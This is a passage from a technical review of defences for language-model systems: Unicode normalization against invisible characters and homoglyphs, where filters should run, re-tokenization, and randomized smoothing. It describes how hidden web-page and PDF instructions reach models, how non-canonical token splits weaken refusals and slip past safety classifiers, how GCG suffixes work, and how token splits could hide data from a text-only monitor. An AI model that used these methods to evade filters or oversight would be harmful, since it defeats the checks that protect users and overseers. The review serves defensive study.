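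It's unclear how much the trick helped the senders. More than 99% of the messages triggered other parts of Microsoft's protection, such as checks on sender reputation and links. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that delivered much of the campaign, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same result with and without the invisible characters. Filters that rely more on matching words might have done worse.

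Microsoft advises defenders to "normalize before you match" and to normalize an email before an AI assistant reads it. The standard Unicode normalization forms would not be enough, because they keep tag characters. Microsoft's own filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible text. This canonicalizes the text by its appearance, so characters that don't show in the picture can't reach the output.

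Outside flag emojis, these characters are so rare in legitimate email that their presence is strong evidence of manipulation. A filter can keep that evidence by recording that it found the characters before deleting them.

### How well cleaners repair homoglyphs

Invisible characters are relatively easy to handle because the defender can delete them. Homoglyphs are harder because the defender has to replace each one with the letter it imitates. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, compared several ways of doing this on tweets. They collected real homoglyph substitutions from offensive tweets, applied them to a set of clean tweets and measured how closely each method restored 28,746 of the originals. They used cosine similarity, on which identical texts score 1.

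| Method | Tweets with added homoglyphs | Real offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No cleaning | 0.64 | 0.53 |

In the direct method, a language model decided which characters to replace with Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model filled in the blanks from context. The direct method did better, probably because a homoglyph's shape helps identify the letter it replaced. The two standard normalization forms scored about the same as leaving the tweets unchanged, within 0.02.

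The last column comes from 700 real tweets, which Cooper and colleagues compared with versions repaired by hand. All methods scored lower on these, and the smaller Llama model did worse than Unidecode, a simple program that converts text to basic Latin characters. So the good results don't extend to every language model. Most of the homoglyphs were Cyrillic, so it's also unclear how well the methods would handle other alphabets.

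All four automatic hate-speech detectors caught more of the hateful tweets after the text was repaired. One caught 16% of them in their original form, 75% after the direct repair by GPT-4o-mini and 78% after repair by hand.

A benchmark called "Fire Extinguishers Full of Gasoline" covers more tools and more kinds of attack. It has 435,864 observations from eight cleaning tools, six types of attack, three text-classification tasks and two small language models. *Adversarial-Text Defense*, by the developers of disarm (formerly translit), reports that plain normalization gave no protection against homoglyphs in these tests and very little against the other attacks. It also reports that ftfy, a popular library for repairing garbled text, made no meaningful difference.

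Unidecode made the classifiers less accurate in one case, on text with invisible characters. It converted those characters into visible ones, which added meaningless tokens.

Unidecode's main weakness against homoglyphs is that it converts letters by sound. The Cyrillic letter р looks like a Latin p but sounds like an r, so "paypal" disguised with a Cyrillic first letter becomes "raypal". Cyrillic а, е and о convert to the same Latin letters whether matched by sound or by appearance. This helps explain why, in the study by Cooper and colleagues, Unidecode was better than nothing but far from reliable. The disarm tool instead converts letters by appearance, using the table from Unicode Technical Standard 39.

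The benchmark's main measure is exact match recovery. If C is the attack that alters a text t, and P is the cleaner, then

recovery = share of texts t for which P(C(t)) = P(t)

This is almost the same as requiring a canonicalizer to give equivalent inputs the same output. But it doesn't test whether the output keeps the meaning, so it is little help in measuring damage to legitimate text.

Disarm's developers first reported a perfect score of 1.000 for the tool, but they now call that result a sanity check because it covered only 18 hand-picked Cyrillic look-alikes. On a broader set of 1,314 look-alikes, disarm scored between 0.63 and 0.68, the tools that convert by sound scored at most 0.19, and NFKC scored 0.10. NFKC scored above zero presumably because the broader set includes styled letters that it can convert.

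The tool neutralized about 95% of the individual look-alikes, but a text counts as an exact match only if the tool fixes all of them. If a text contained eight look-alikes and the tool had an independent 95% chance of fixing each, it would restore the whole text only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. A filter that needs only one readable keyword could therefore benefit more than the exact-match score suggests.

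These figures come from developers who evaluated their own product. The attack also took its look-alike characters from the Unicode table the tool uses, which gives the tool an advantage it wouldn't have against an attacker who took them from another source.

### What the tables miss

Real phishing text includes many altered characters that a lookup table can't resolve. disarm's *Threat Model*, which sets out the tool's limits, cites results on BitAbuse, a 2025 collection that includes real phishing messages. Looking up characters in a table restored only about 35% of the altered words, while a model that used the surrounding characters restored about 96%. Context helps because a symbol can stand for different letters in different words, and because a reader can often infer the letter behind a symbol that isn't in the table.

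No table is likely to list every lookalike character. Unicode 17.0 has 159,801 characters, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, and any of them might resemble a letter in some font. In 2020, researchers used machine learning to find thousands of homoglyphs for letters. Only about 11% of these were in the Unicode table when the developers of disarm checked. Cooper and colleagues also found previously unseen homoglyphs in offensive tweets in every year from 2009 to 2022.

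Even a complete table of single characters would miss some disguises, such as "rn" for "m", because disarm replaces only one character at a time. It also doesn't detect a disguised word written entirely in another alphabet if none of the word's letters appear in the table.

Some disguises are valid text in ordinary characters, which a Unicode table doesn't change. For *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022), a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) altered hate speech by hand to try to get it past an early text cleaner. Some used homoglyphs and decorative fonts, but others used only ordinary characters, with punctuation inside words, typos and repeated letters.

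A language model can undo many such disguises because it uses context, but it needs far more computation than a table. It may also change a spelling that the writer intended, or follow an instruction in the text it is cleaning. The developers of translit recommend their tool as a fast first layer of defence. A defender could then run a language model only on messages that still contain suspicious characters, but this would miss disguises made of ordinary letters.

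## Where must normalization happen, and what legitimate text does it damage?

Even a perfect text cleaner gives no protection if it runs at the wrong point. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check an input before canonicalizing it. Canonicalization can then create the string that the check was supposed to block.

### A filter that runs too early

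Suppose a company's internal software treats the word "delete" as a command, so a filter blocks every incoming message that contains it. The example comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*, which the Consortium has not maintained since 2014, though the problem is the same today. A message arrives with the word in circled letters:

1. The filter searches the message for "delete". The circled letters ⓓⓔⓛⓔⓣⓔ have different code points, so it finds no match and lets the message through.
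2. A later program applies NFKC, which turns circled letters into ordinary ones.
3. The message now contains "delete", and no filter checks it again.

If NFKC runs first, the filter receives "delete" and blocks the message.

Deleting characters can do the same damage. If an invisible character sits in the middle of "delete", a filter looking for that word misses it, and a cleaner that runs later removes the character and restores the word. For this reason the Unicode Consortium advises programs that can't convert a character to replace it with a visible marker instead of dropping it.

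Length limits also need to be checked after normalization. One rare Arabic character stands for a whole phrase, and NFKC expands it to 18 characters. A message of 1,000 such characters would meet a 1,000-character limit before normalization and then grow to 18,000.

MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second decoding can produce dangerous text after the check. In an AI system, the second decoder may be the language model itself. A model can often read circled letters without help, and the models that Graves tested wrote short programs to decode invisible ones. Input filters run before this decoding, so they don't check the result. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) recommends that systems treat any decoded or transformed text as untrusted until they have classified it again. For an agent, that means checking the input it receives, the text it decodes and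 the actions it is about to take.

### The Spotify takeover

Repeating a normalization step is harmless only if the second pass changes nothing. Spotify discovered that its canonicalizer failed this test after a user wrote on the support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum's manager challenged him to take over the manager's account, and within minutes that account had a new playlist and password.

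Spotify allowed Unicode in user names and reduced each name to a canonical form so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" could not be separate accounts. In 2013, its engineers described a fault in this process, using the example of ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, a name written in small raised capitals. The canonicalizer turned this name into BIGBIRD on the first pass and bigbird on the second.

At registration, the system normalized the username once, found no account called BIGBIRD and created one. When the new user asked to reset the password, the system again normalized the name once and emailed them a link. When they used the link, the system normalized the name a further time, which turned BIGBIRD into bigbird, and set the new password on the bigbird account, which belonged to someone else.

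Spotify had taken its rules from an existing standard that guaranteed idempotence only for characters in Unicode 3.2, which did not include the raised capitals. The software originally gave an error for characters outside that set, but an upgrade from Python 2.4 to 2.5 silently removed the error. Spotify's lasting fix was to run the canonicalizer twice on each name and reject the name if the results differed.

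*PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre, 2017), published by the internet standards body IETF, is a newer standard for user names, passwords and similar text. Its rules are not always idempotent either, because normalizing after lowercasing can bring capitals back. A program should therefore repeat them until the output stops changing. An IETF draft adds that the program should reject text that is still changing after a reasonable number of passes.

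### Giving the filter and the model the same text

Normalizing before filtering still fails if the filter normalizes only its own copy of the message. Suppose the filter deletes the invisible characters and approves the harmless trivia question that remains, but the system sends the model the original message. The model then receives the hidden instruction that the filter deleted. The system has to send the model the exact string that the filter approved.

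Any later conversion can break that match. Ullrich (2025), in *Unicode*, advises against converting text after validation, but notes that some platforms do so unintentionally when they insert text into a database. Barnett and Barnett, in *Lost In Ⲧ𝖗𝛂ռ𝔰𝕝𝚊𝔱Ꭵ𝞼𝘯*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, compare the components of a web service to players in a game of telephone and advise developers to confirm which normalization form each component uses. NFC leaves all eleven letters of the last word in their title unchanged, while NFKC turns six of them into ordinary Latin letters, so two components that use different forms would pass on different words.

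Joining two normalized strings can also produce text that isn't normalized, as the Unicode Consortium points out. If one string ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each can be in NFC, but the joined text is not, because NFC would write "â" as one character. Chat systems assemble prompts from instructions, user messages and retrieved documents, so the final check should come after assembly.

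### Text that readers never see

A person and a model can see different text in the same web page or PDF. Programs that extract text from a web page usually keep the words and ignore the styling, including any styling that hides words from readers.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this in September with a fake council page about bin collections. It contained six instructions for AI assistants, such as to email private files to an outside address or to say that the £52 subscription was free. Four reached the model as ordinary page text:

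- one in a block that the page's styling hid;
- one in white text on a white background;
- one in an element a single pixel in size;
- one in a visible note.

The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and in the description attached to an image.

Saxton asked about the bins through three routes. Each time, the model answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton still doesn't rely on this, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control." In Saxton's system, only one component may read web pages, and its tools can't change anything. If any other component reads a page anyway, a separate program blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of that run.

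An instruction that looks ordinary may be enough for an attack. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer, which software reads and people don't see, also contained a sixth question. Both assistants solved it but noted that it wasn't on the printed page. They didn't comply with the stranger hidden requests, such as one for a cryptographic signature. Neither added a sixth question when given the ordinary version. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the result shows this can happen but not how often.

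Unicode normalization would have changed nothing in either experiment, because the hidden words used ordinary letters. A program could instead take a picture of the page and read the text from that, as Microsoft's email filter can. This should remove the three invisible instructions and the sixth question. But it would keep the visible note and always lose image descriptions, which can contain information the model needs.

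### Comparing the two versions

A defender who has both the raw and the cleaned text can compare them and log every difference. For character normalization, this takes little work. The Unicode Consortium notes that much text is already in NFC and that a program can verify this very quickly. Text containing only ASCII characters, the basic set on an English keyboard, stays the same in all four normalization forms. Logging the removed characters as code point numbers is safer than copying them, because an AI assistant that later reads the log would otherwise receive the hidden text.

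A difference between the original and normalized text is, alone, weak evidence of an attack. Di Cristofaro collected a year of Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands, about 200,000 words and emojis, and counted 899 items that NFKC would change, 765 of them from Forever21. A filter that blocked every message that normalization changes would stop a lot of ordinary marketing. The log therefore has to distinguish a decorative letter from, say, a long run of invisible characters.

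### Why the training data should stay raw

In October 2026, *DeBERTa-ConPara* reported that normalizing training data can backfire for detectors of AI-written text. Much of its training data came from RAID, a collection that contains many texts both in their original form and with various disguises. Three of the disguises only substitute or insert characters, so normalization turns the disguised text back into an exact copy of the original, which routine deduplication then deletes. This cut a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The detector would have learned to cope with those disguises from the deleted texts.

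The researchers trained detectors on either raw or normalized data, then tested each one with and without normalizing the incoming text. The table shows the share of AI-written texts each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Training data | Incoming text | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
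| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% |

Nearly all the variation came from homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. The detector in the last row caught only 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw data raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and also normalizing the incoming text raised both to 96.98%, the same rate as for undisguised text.

The benefit of normalizing incoming text is well supported, because each comparison uses the same trained detector with and without the normalizer. With the normalizer in place, the benefit of training on raw data is less certain, because it is about 2 percentage points and three training runs of a single configuration differed by up to 10.68 points. Without the normalizer, training on raw data added 14 points, so it is mainly useful against disguises that the normalizer misses.

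Normalizing the incoming text made no measurable difference on two other English collections without such disguises. This is good evidence that it does little harm to ordinary English. But the cleaner also removes accents and all format characters, which English rarely uses, so the result may not hold for languages that rely on them.

### Damage to other scripts

Removing accents changes words in many languages. In Spanish, "papá" (dad) becomes "papa" (potato). In Russian, the mark over й counts as an accent, so "мой" (my) becomes "мои", the plural form. Mapping look-alikes to Latin letters does more harm. Every letter in the Russian word "сор" (litter) looks like a Latin one, so the mapping can turn it into the English word "cop". Greek also has look-alikes, such as ο for o.

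Deleting zero-width characters can also damage legitimate text. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to keep parts of a word from running together, for example after the prefix of many verbs. In Sinhala, the first word of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner that makes the font combine two consonants. Without it, the word looks wrong to a Sinhala reader. A language model would probably still interpret most such words correctly, but users would see misspellings if the system returned the cleaned text to them.

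Many emojis depend on joiners too. The transgender flag combines a white flag, a variation selector, a joiner and a transgender symbol. Di Cristofaro found that a popular text analysis tool split it into a flag and a symbol, so the emoji disappeared from the results. Someone using that tool to study how people discuss gender would draw conclusions from altered text.

Di Cristofaro also found that NFKC reduced the number of different characters in a test file from 8,160 to 5,850, or by 28%. NFKC changed 31 emojis and their variants, such as ™, which became the letters TM. These figures include each character once, however rare it is, so they don't show how much NFKC damages a typical message.

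### Mathematics, code and authorship

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", partly because mathematicians use different styles of letter for different things. NFKC turns ℝ, the usual symbol for the real numbers, into a plain R, which may already mean something else in the same proof. It can also change quantities, because it writes ¼ as 1/4. In a recipe, 2¼ cups of flour becomes 21/4 cups, which reads as 5¼.

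Most source code is safe from the four normalization forms because it is mainly ASCII, but other steps in a cleaner can damage it. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so collapsing spaces can break a program or change what it does. Programs that handle text may also contain unusual characters on purpose. For example, a test may include a zero-width space to check whether the software removes it. If a cleaner removes that character from the test, the test no longer checks anything.

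Small typing habits can help show who wrote a text and on what device. One writer uses curly quotation marks and another straight ones, and some software stores é as two characters. Normalization erases such clues, along with any invisible watermark that a developer added to detect copied text. Saint-Andre observes that such transformations are rarely reversible. Once a program has turned "StPeter" into "stpeter", nobody can tell from the output which letters were capitals. Di Cristofaro's remedy is to store the original form beside the normalized one.

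### Rules for each kind of text

Much of this damage comes from applying one rule everywhere. Saint-Andre's standard instead has separate profiles for user names, passwords and nicknames. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, applies NFKC to user names when people register, according to *Let's talk about usernames*. Python applies NFKC to variable names but not to text in quotation marks. The Unicode Consortium's security standard describes limited contexts in which an identifier may contain joiners, so a program doesn't have to either allow them everywhere or delete them all.

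A defender could extend this approach to the text that an AI system handles:

| Kind of text | Treatment | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| User names | NFKC and lower case; refuse names that change on a second pass | Look-alikes from other alphabets |
| English prose | NFC; delete invisible characters outside emojis | Styled letters and look-alikes |
| Persian or Sinhala prose | NFC; keep joiners where the script uses them | Hidden bits in optional joiners |
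| Mathematics and code | NFC for formulas, no change to code; flag suspicious characters | Anything that the flagging rules miss |

Keeping more of the original makes it harder to give the filter and the model the same text. *basic-text 0.19.2*, the documentation of a text-handling library, summarizes advice from the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, that programs should normalize only when an operation needs it, and not for storage, because users may have intended the distinctions that normalization removes. If a model needs the original text of a formula or program, the filter can check it along with several normalized versions, and hold the message if any of them contains something forbidden. This avoids damaging the text, but it takes more computation and gives the filter more chances to block something harmless.

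Using different rules for each kind of text also requires the system to identify which kind it has received. This is easy on a registration form, which has a separate box for the user name, but harder in a chat message, which can mix Russian, algebra and Python. An attacker can also label any text as code so that it gets lighter normalization.

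## Does re-tokenizing text break attacks?

Re-tokenizing changes a string's tokens without changing its text. One string can have many token sequences, so giving a filter and a model the same string doesn't determine which tokens the model processes. Defenders use "re-tokenizing" for two opposite operations, restoring the canonical tokens and splitting tokens at random to disrupt an adversarial suffix. Restoring the canonical tokens has better support as a defence, but it stops only attackers who can choose tokens directly, and most can't.

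### One word, many splits

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. To build one, developers split a large collection of text into single bytes (single characters, in unaccented English text) and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Suppose the merges include a + t and, later, c + at. To encode "cat", the tokenizer starts with c, a and t and applies the merges in the order it learned them, which gives c + at and then cat. These rules always produce the same tokens for the same text, and that sequence of tokens is called the canonical tokenization.

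The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, so a model can also process c + at or c + a + t. Similarly, the Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into p + enguin, but peng + uin is also valid (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps where a token could end, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, or 64 for "penguin". The true number is lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the text. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of splits, according to Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

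The canonical split needn't look natural. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T + hing, not Th + ing.

### Restoring the canonical tokens

Canonical re-tokenization turns a token sequence t into text and encodes the text again:

c(t) = encode(decode(t))

This meets both conditions for a canonicalizer, since the text stays the same and all sequences that spell it get the same output.

If a word can be split into tokens in four valid ways, a sender who controls the tokens can hide 2 bits in the choice of split. Re-tokenizing removes both bits and leaves the text unchanged. Few other rewrites in this field remove their target completely without damaging the text.

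Chat systems use control tokens to mark things like the end of a user's turn. If an attacker spells out such a marker in ordinary characters, the encoder can turn it into the real control token unless it is configured not to. Geh and colleagues also note that different tokens sometimes decode to the same string. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. Because the encoder gives one output per string, re-tokenizing erases any choice between two such tokens, whether it was an attacker's or a legitimate one.

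Re-tokenizing leaves anything in the text itself intact. An adversarial suffix that arrives as text is already in canonical form when it reaches the model, so encoding it again does nothing. Messages hidden in word choice mostly survive too. Yan and Murawaki (2025) tested this with three models in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*. Their sender encoded a random 128-bit message in the choice of each next token, and the receiver had only the text. If the sender's model wrote "nobody" as no + body, the receiver's tokenizer read it as one token, and a single such error can spoil the rest of the message. Only about 5% to 10% of the messages failed, and a sender who avoids ambiguous tokens can reduce that to zero.

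### Breaking tokens at random

The other operation uses BPE-dropout, which researchers first developed for training. The tokenizer skips each merge with some probability, so "studying" might become study + ing. A dropout rate of 0 produces the canonical tokens, and a rate of 1 splits the text into single characters or bytes.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested re-tokenization against adversarial suffixes. They reasoned that a suffix found by automated search depends on a specific combination of tokens, while an ordinary request should stay understandable when its tokens are broken up. The 20-token suffixes came from a search against two open chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco. A third model, Falcon, was not used in the search. The table shows attack success rates without dropout and at a dropout rate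 of 0.4, which worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Model | Dropout rate | Harmful request with suffix | Harmful request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 79% | 6% |
| Vicuna | 0.4 | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 0 | 95% | 31% |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 52% | 33% |
| Falcon | 0 | 70% | 78% |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 78% | 73% |

The defence weakened the attack on the two models it was tuned for, but half the attempts still worked. We can learn little from Falcon, since it complied with most harmful requests anyway.

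More worryingly, the last column shows that breaking up the tokens nearly doubled the success of harmful requests with no attack attached on Vicuna. Jain and colleagues concluded that models are "not good at abstaining when the proper tokenization is disrupted". They speculated that developers could fix this by fine-tuning with BPE-dropout, so that models learn to refuse broken-up requests as well.

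Re-tokenizing also made answers to harmless prompts somewhat worse. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Vicuna fell from 54% to 48% and Guanaco from 53% to 49%. Splitting text into more tokens also uses more of the limited space for a prompt.

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with a suffix that left the tokenizer almost nothing to split. With dropout on, this suffix did no better than the original against Vicuna or Guanaco. The test is weak because the search for the suffix ran without dropout. An attacker who searched for a suffix that works across many random splits might do better.

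### Meaning survives, refusals weaken

Later work has made it clearer why random splitting might backfire. Models cope surprisingly well with splits they never met in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran three models on 20 benchmarks with the prompts split in unusual ways, and measured how much of their normal performance they kept:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
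|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The strongest model lost the least, so the loss may be smaller in today's models. Unusual splits can even improve performance. Llama's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them.

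Zheng and colleagues traced this tolerance to instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and responses. Before this stage, models often grasped the meaning but treated the text as misspelled and replied with misspelled nonsense. The tolerance isn't complete. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo 2 through training and found that different splits of a prompt came to produce more similar internal states in most layers, but never identical ones.

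Re-tokenizing a request seems to weaken a model's refusals more than its understanding. Geh and colleagues searched for ways to split harmful requests into tokens, without changing the text, so that three models would answer them. They scored each response from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a fully useful one. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2.

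The same splits also got more harmful requests past safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests for harm. Llama Guard missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16.2% when they were split. ShieldGemma already missed 53.3% in canonical form, so it offered little protection even before the splits raised that to 63.3%.

Geh and colleagues attribute this to how much text each stage of training uses. A model learns the meaning of words from an enormous amount of text, enough for some of that knowledge to extend to unusual splits. Safety training comes later, uses much less data and covers only canonical tokens. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model differently.

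If this explanation is right, random re-tokenization moves a prompt away from the text that safety training covered, and canonical re-tokenization moves it back. The rise on Vicuna from 6% to 11% fits this. So does a smaller test by Geh and colleagues, who sampled splits of one request for malware at random instead of searching for them. Splits far enough from the canonical form drew unsafe responses. All of these models are old, and a developer who has since trained refusals on broken tokens may see no such effect. Without evidence of that, a defender who uses random splits should measure their effect on plain harmful requests as well as on the attack.

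### Who can choose the tokens

Users of an ordinary chatbot send text, which the provider's tokenizer encodes, so they can't submit peng + uin or use the attack by Geh and colleagues. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can feed it any tokens, but they can also skip the re-tokenization step or remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Canonical re-tokenization therefore adds little protection in either case.

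Re-tokenizing matters more inside systems whose components exchange tokens instead of text. *ProRL Agent* (2026), for example, describes an agent training system that sends token IDs directly to the model and keeps the tokens of the model's earlier replies unchanged in later prompts. If an attacker controlled one component of such a system, a filter that checked only the decoded text would not detect an unusual split of that text into tokens.

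Models also produce non-canonical tokens on their own. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, 2025) gave commercial and open models the same prompts 100 times each and looked for identical answers with different token counts. They found some from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, mostly in languages other than English. In one German translation by an open model, the same sentence took 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another. Since providers charge by the token, the second run would cost 7.7% more for the same text. A model could also leak data by encoding it in how it splits text into tokens, much like Lampson's example of a program that leaks data through its bill, though nobody has reported a model doing this.

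After one of the OpenAI models split a word into non-canonical tokens, it typically split the word the same way when it came up again. So the splits in a model's earlier output can influence its later output, and a monitor that reads only the text can't detect that. Re-encoding the earlier output before the model continues would remove this influence.

### Small changes in spelling

Canonical re-tokenization also fails when the attacker changes the text slightly, because the altered text has its own canonical form. *TokenBreak*, by Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), tested such changes on nine classifiers that detect spam, toxic comments or prompt injection. The changes made the tokenizer split a word into unfamiliar pieces, but people and language models could still read it.

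How often this worked depended heavily on the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding builds a word by applying a fixed list of merges, and WordPiece repeatedly takes the longest piece in its vocabulary, starting from the left, so a change at the start of a word can alter every piece. Unigram compares possible splits of the whole word and picks the most probable, which often keeps the telltale word as a single token.

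Schulz and colleagues therefore put a Unigram tokenizer in front of the six vulnerable classifiers. It splits the text, and a program then converts the pieces into tokens in the classifier's vocabulary. The table shows the share of previously detected texts that got past each classifier, before and after this change.

| Task | Byte-pair encoding | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.1% → 0% | 11.9% → 0.2% | 0% |
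| Spam | 4.3% → 4.1% | 78.9% → 29.7% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 25.3% → 18.9% | 76.1% → 22.9% | 0% |

The average over the six fell from 33.1% to 12.6% without any retraining. This suggests that the tokenizer is part of the problem. The comparison between classifiers can't establish that alone, because the classifiers also differ in design and training.

The zeros in the last column need some caution because they cover only texts that the classifier caught in their original form, and the Unigram classifier for prompt injection caught just 35.6% of the original texts. Schulz and colleagues also mention another researcher's attack on Unigram tokenizers, although language models often can't fully understand the text it produces.

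### Distorted training

Re-encoding text can cause a problem when developers train a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and the trainer makes the tokens of good answers more likely. If the system stores the answer as text and encodes it again, the trainer may adjust tokens that the model did not generate. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "having", which a model generated as h + aving and the tokenizer re-encoded as hav + ing.

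Engineers call this retokenization drift. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by Microsoft Research's Agent Lightning team on the blog of vLLM, a program for running language models, also lists two causes that change more than how the text is split into tokens. Software may reformat a model's request to use a tool, and two programs may lay out the same conversation differently. The usual remedy is to pass the original tokens through the whole system, which LMSYS (2026) calls "Token-In-Token-Out". Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", which canonical re-tokenization breaks.

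Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how re-tokenization affects single training steps. For a small model learning three-digit addition, they computed one update from a batch of eight answers, another from the same answers with some tokens split in two, and a third from a different batch for comparison. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did, and splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. The shifts also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up over a training run.

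Real re-encoding changes far fewer tokens than that. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded the answers of four models, up to 5.2% of the answers changed, but no more than 0.08% of the tokens did. Most of the changes merged tokens, whereas the experiment had split them. The rate depends on the model and the kind of text. Yan and Murawaki had models continue web text in English, Japanese and Chinese, and found differences in 34% to 66% of 400-token passages, though in fewer than 0.5% of the tokens.

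Dong and Qin also trained pairs of models on school mathematics problems, one on the original tokens and one with a tenth of those tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens ended with higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero even when tokens are split at more than 100 times the highest rate they found in practice. Ordinary re-encoding does cause distortion, but it probably lowers final accuracy very little.

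A developer can also avoid most of the conflict by canonicalizing only what the model is about to read. The trainer then uses the exact prompt the model received and the exact reply it wrote. Training on each call separately, as He and colleagues describe, is correct but processes the shared beginning of a long conversation again for every call. To save work, their system joins consecutive calls when the tokens match. Only 36% of their coding agent's runs could be joined into a single sequence. The others split partly because of re-tokenization and partly because agents summarize their history or start helper agents.

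### Models that write only canonical tokens

The conflict largely disappears if the model writes only canonical token sequences. Vieira and colleagues ensure this by ruling out, at each step, every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. Checking each step is enough because, under byte-pair encoding, any beginning of a canonical sequence is also canonical. The model's text then encodes back to the tokens it wrote, so the way the text is split into tokens can't carry a hidden message, and the trainer gets the right tokens. Reformatted tool requests and differing layouts would still cause drift.

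In theory the restriction can only improve a model's predictions of text, because real training text never contains the excluded sequences. If an unrestricted model writes canonical sequences with probability Z, then discarding the non-canonical ones and rescaling the remaining probabilities improves its predictions by log₂(1/Z) bits per text, or 1 bit at Z = 0.5. The measured gains are small. With the step-by-step method, Vieira and colleagues reduced the average number of bits that Llama 3.1 8B needed to encode a Wikipedia passage from 248.2 to 245.8, about 1%. Chatzi and colleagues independently developed the same idea and found that the restricted models matched ordinary ones in performance and speed.

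Vieira and colleagues' fast test sometimes rejected canonical tokens because real tokenizers cut text at spaces and punctuation before applying any merges, so they had to add a list of exceptions. They also warn that restricting models to canonical tokenizations might make them less robust to rare spellings and noisy or adversarial text, but they didn't test this.

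## How does randomized smoothing blunt an adversarial suffix, and what does its guarantee cover?

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a prompt and damages each one slightly in a different way, in the hope of breaking the attack while preserving the prompt's meaning. It can stop an adversarial suffix that arrives as ordinary text, which canonical re-tokenization leaves unchanged. Its mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack that is only roughly true of suffixes and is false for harmful requests written in ordinary persuasive language.

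### Why a suffix breaks easily

To find an adversarial suffix, an attacker runs a program that adds filler to the end of a harmful request, tries many small changes to the filler, keeps the one that brings the model closest to complying, and repeats. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) calculate that the best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), queries the model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix.

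The search for an adversarial suffix tests only whether the exact string works, so it doesn't favour strings that would still work after small changes. Changing one character can also change how the surrounding text is split into tokens, so the model no longer receives the tokens the search selected.

Robey and colleagues measured this on GCG suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

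### SmoothLLM step by step

Their defence, SmoothLLM, doesn't need to know where the suffix is, or whether there is one:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
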